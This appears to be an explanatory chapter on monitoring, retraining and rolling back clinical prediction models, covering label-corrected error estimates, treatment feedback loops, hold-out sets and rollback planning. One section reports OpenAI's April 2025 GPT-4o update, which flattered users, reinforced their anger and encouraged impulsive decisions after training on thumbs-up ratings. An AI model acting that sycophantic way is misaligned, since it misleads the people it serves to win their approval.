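The guarantee assumes that any rise since certification in the share of cases that are uncertain but right is no larger than the share that are confident but wrong. Only labelled data can confirm this. The monitor also failed for some methods that adapt only the last layer when it relied on uncertainty, but it worked with another measure. A hospital could use such a monitor for early warning during the 30-day wait, but should look for other evidence before withdrawing a version.

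Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid that assumption by using a few true labels to correct many machine-made ones:

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases by machine labels + (true error on labelled cases − error on the same cases by machine labels)

Suppose the error rate calculated from machine labels is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 10% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 13%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (13 − 10) = 15%. Inaccurate machine labels make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

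The combined method was modestly faster than true labels alone. In an image test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, the error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone, and a monitor without labels raised none. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. The total allowance for false alarms was a generous 25%. The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same period, but the triage model's newest labels describe patients from a month ago.

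### Alarms on inputs and alarms on outcomes

An alarm on inputs comes early because it doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, but it often doesn't indicate a problem. A hospital that tests 50 inputs every day, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, will get a false alarm every two days on average. Even a real change may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits on several kinds of distorted image. Of these distortions, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate above the tolerated limit, although it looks the mildest to a person.

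Some input changes matter. In the first wave of Covid-19, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The sensible response to an input alarm is to look for a cause the same day, such as new equipment or a broken data feed. An outcome alarm is stronger evidence of a problem because it is based on actual errors, and it justifies a re-test or a rollback, but it can't be raised until labels are available.

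AI judges can supply substitute labels sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a medical imaging system in which a language model produces these labels and people inspect the cases where the labels disagree with the product's output. However, the judge can also change. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing products in which a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that saw such a jump might withdraw a product that had not changed. It can guard against this by having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled.

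### How a model alters its own evidence

Outcomes can also mislead, because successful treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. This effect, seen in the earlier example of a feedback loop, distorts monitoring as well as retraining. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes it in a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis.

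In that example, the triage model flagged 90 patients and treatment prevented 30 deteriorations. Suppose the model also missed 10 patients, so 100 would have deteriorated without early treatment. The records then contain 70 true cases, of which the model flagged 60, so measured sensitivity is 60/70, or 0.86, although the model still finds 90% of the patients who need help. At that measured sensitivity, the trigger of 226 flags in 260 true cases would fire in about two periods out of three. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as a model becomes more successful.

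Silent running suffers from the same effect. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 90 of the 100 patients, with 84 in common, and 4 patients escape both. Staff treat only those the old version flags. If treatment again prevents a third of deteriorations, the records show:

| Flagged by | Patients who would deteriorate untreated | Recorded true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 84 | 56 |
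| Old version only | 6 | 4 |
| New version only | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

The old version's measured sensitivity is 60/70 (0.86) and the new version's is 62/70 (0.89), although the two are equally good. After release, the bias reverses and the old version, now running silently, appears better, so the hospital might roll back a sound update.

A harmful model can also look accurate. If doctors withhold treatment from patients because a model predicts they will die even with it, more of those patients die and the predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when this happens, and that a fall in measured discrimination (how well the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients) can be a sign that the model is helping.

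### Retraining on altered records

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated what happens when developers retrain a model on records that its use has changed. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston. For a model predicting death, they split the records into ten periods and trained the model on the first. They imitated its use in the next period by changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, then retrained it on the altered records and repeated the process. After each round they set the cut-off to keep sensitivity at 90%, so any damage appeared as lower specificity.

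The model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The team's 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, shows the largest loss at the lowest level of use, where the model's warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. Specificity there fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which means 730 false alarms instead of 560 among 1,000 patients who would survive. Averaged over all rounds, the fall at this level was smaller, from 0.60 to 0.48.

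Models also made each other less accurate. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if a model for predicting kidney injury was already in use, because preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths. When both ran at once, acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other model's prediction out of date, which cut effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

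These figures shouldn't be read as forecasts, because nobody knows in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how well the treatment will work. To represent neglect, the preprint's simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly scored as low-risk. This may explain part of the loss, since catching 90% of deaths becomes much harder when some of them have low scores. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and real developers face it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes a Scottish risk score, notes that family doctors could already see the previous version's scores and might act on them, which could affect the data for its replacement.

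### Remedies and their ethical costs

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies, giving the model information about which patients had received care because of a prediction and excluding those patients from training. Neither fully repaired the damage, and exclusion also removes many of the high-risk patients whose data are most useful for training. The team still recommends recording when a prediction influences care, because most other remedies require that information.

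One of these is to reweight the data. If staff treat three quarters of patients with certain readings, each untreated patient with those readings can count as four. This works only if the records include everything that influenced the decision to treat. It also fails where staff treat everyone, because there are no untreated patients to count.

A hold-out set avoids these problems by withholding the score from some patients, who otherwise receive normal care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the set's size is chosen well, total costs can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population. At that rate, total costs quadruple when the population grows eightfold.

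At a single hospital, a holdout would do considerable harm and yield data slowly. Holding out 5% of the triage model's patients would mean that one true case a week had no chance of being flagged. If the model would have flagged 90% of these cases and treatment would have prevented a third of the flagged deteriorations, about 16 patients a year would deteriorate unnecessarily. The hospital would collect 52 unaltered true cases a year, so reaching 400 would take nearly eight years.

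*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose which patients go without a risk score. Random selection gives the most representative data, but doctors would withhold useful information from patients who had not agreed to it. Selecting whole hospitals or areas keeps care equal within each place but makes it depend on where people live. Volunteers can consent, but they differ from other patients, so the retrained model may serve under-represented groups badly. Chislett and colleagues still think hold-out sets are generally necessary, because an inaccurate score can harm everyone.

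That argument is more convincing for a national score with mild consequences than for an emergency department. A hold-out set is easiest to justify at a model's first release, when nobody yet knows whether the model helps and a staged rollout leaves some patients without it anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A ChatGPT update shows that a version can pass every stage before full release and still have to be rolled back. OpenAI began releasing the update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

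OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

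The update did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check for this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to win approval will do well in a test of approval, however many people take part. A release test should include at least one measure that was not used in training. OpenAI could have tested the model against its existing specification of how its models should behave, which has an entire section against sycophancy, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

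The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The product had 500 million weekly users, and the faulty version had been in general use for about three days before the rollback began.

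OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behaviour problems, such as sycophancy or deception, can now block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. The company added sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The most useful change is that behaviour problems can now block a launch, because testers had raised a warning before the release and it did not stop the update.

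### Deciding to roll back

Restoring an old version is also a release, and it can do harm because the old version may be out of date. Suppose the triage model loses a percentage point of sensitivity each quarter and the hospital replaced it after six months, when its sensitivity was 0.88. Three months later it would be at 0.87. If the new version has fallen to 0.85, rolling back saves about one patient every two and a half weeks, but if the new version is at 0.88, rolling back makes things worse. If the hospital has kept the old version running silently, it can compare the two on the same recent patients, provided it allows for the bias described above.

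Staff may also have learned which of the new version's flags to doubt, and rollback brings back the old version's errors. Other systems may have adjusted to the new scores.

An assistant's stored memory can remain after a rollback. If the assistant spent a week writing misleading notes about patients, the restored version will read them. OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The hospital needs to find the notes written since the release and delete or review them. Deleting them all is quicker but loses correct information, such as a newly reported allergy.

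Instead of rolling back, the hospital could lower the cut-off within its tested range, or switch the model off and rely on staff alone. Switching it off is safer when both versions are doubtful.

Suspending a model should require less authority than restoring it. The senior doctor on duty should be able to suspend the model immediately without proving that it is at fault, and the manufacturer should be able to do so at every hospital. A suspended version should return to use only with the consent of the named doctor who approves releases. Abou Mrad and colleagues want rollback criteria, once set, to apply even if an AI judge's scores are improving. Fixed criteria also protect the person who orders a rollback, who may otherwise have to argue with colleagues who spent months on the update.

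A rollback is possible only if the hospital or manufacturer has kept every component on the certified list, the supporting software and a copy of the memory from before the release. Keeping the training code isn't enough, because retraining may not reproduce the same model. The developers of the Scottish risk score had to retrain their model in a second computing environment, because exporting the original could have leaked patient data. The software versions and data splits differed, so they could not match the original training exactly. If a vendor hosts the model, the hospital also needs a contractual right to the previous version for some months after each update.

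The restored version should also have an up-to-date description. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that shows clinicians a model's results only if the model has a versioned label that includes its known failures and the date of its last revalidation.

The triage model's triggers require a full re-test before anyone uses a replaced model. Applied literally to a rollback, this rule would keep the faulty version in service, or leave the hospital without a model, for about 170 days. The change plan should therefore authorise rollback in advance and vary the re-verification with what has changed:

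| Situation | Re-verification |
|---|---|
| The configuration is identical, the patients are similar and the last full re-test is less than 12 months old | Run the 2,000 stored patients, check that the outputs match the old ones, and restore |
| Another component has changed, such as a tool, a laboratory unit or the memory | Partial re-test before restoring |
| The patients have changed or the last full re-test is too old | Restore only if the old version does better on recent patients, then begin a full re-test |
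| Nobody knows the cause of the fault | Suspend the model or restore the old version, then begin a full re-test, because the cause may affect both |

### When every site has its own version

If the triage model learns separately at 100 hospitals, the only earlier version they all share is the one they started from. Rolling back to it is safe if it still suits their patients, but each hospital loses everything its copy has learned, including corrections that may have taken years.

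Each hospital can instead save a copy of the model every night and return to one from before the fault. Since a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85 takes about 118 days to detect, a hospital that kept only 60 copies might find the fault in all of them. It should keep at least six months of copies, along with a dated log of the cases each copy learned from. If the kidney ward's records turn out to be wrong, the developer can go back to the last good copy and repeat the learning without those records. The resulting model has never been in use, so it needs a full re-test, whereas an exact earlier copy may not.

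Monitoring is harder too. Pooling the results from all 100 hospitals would quickly reveal a fault in the shared learning software but would hide a local one. If sensitivity fell by 10 points at one hospital of average size, the overall figure would fall by only 0.1 points. Monitoring each hospital separately causes more false alarms. If each hospital has a 5% chance of one, the manufacturer should expect up to five. To bring the chance of any false alarm down to 5%, each hospital's imaginary gambler would have to turn £1 into £2,000 instead of £20. Detecting a fall in sensitivity to 0.85 would then take about 630 true cases instead of 250, which would take one hospital more than seven months to collect.

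The manufacturer should therefore use both kinds of monitoring, and also run every site's copy on the same set of stored patient records each week. This check doesn't require patient outcomes, and it immediately shows if one copy's outputs differ greatly from the others'. That copy may only have adapted to unusual patients, so the manufacturer should investigate before ordering a rollback. If the cause is in the shared software, learning should stop at every site immediately, but the sites may need to restore versions from different dates.

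An assistant with fixed parameters can have the same problem if it keeps separate memories for each ward or user. The vendor can restore the old model everywhere in a day, but each memory will still contain whatever the faulty version wrote. The vendor needs to record which version wrote each note so it can remove the faulty version's notes at every site without erasing the rest.
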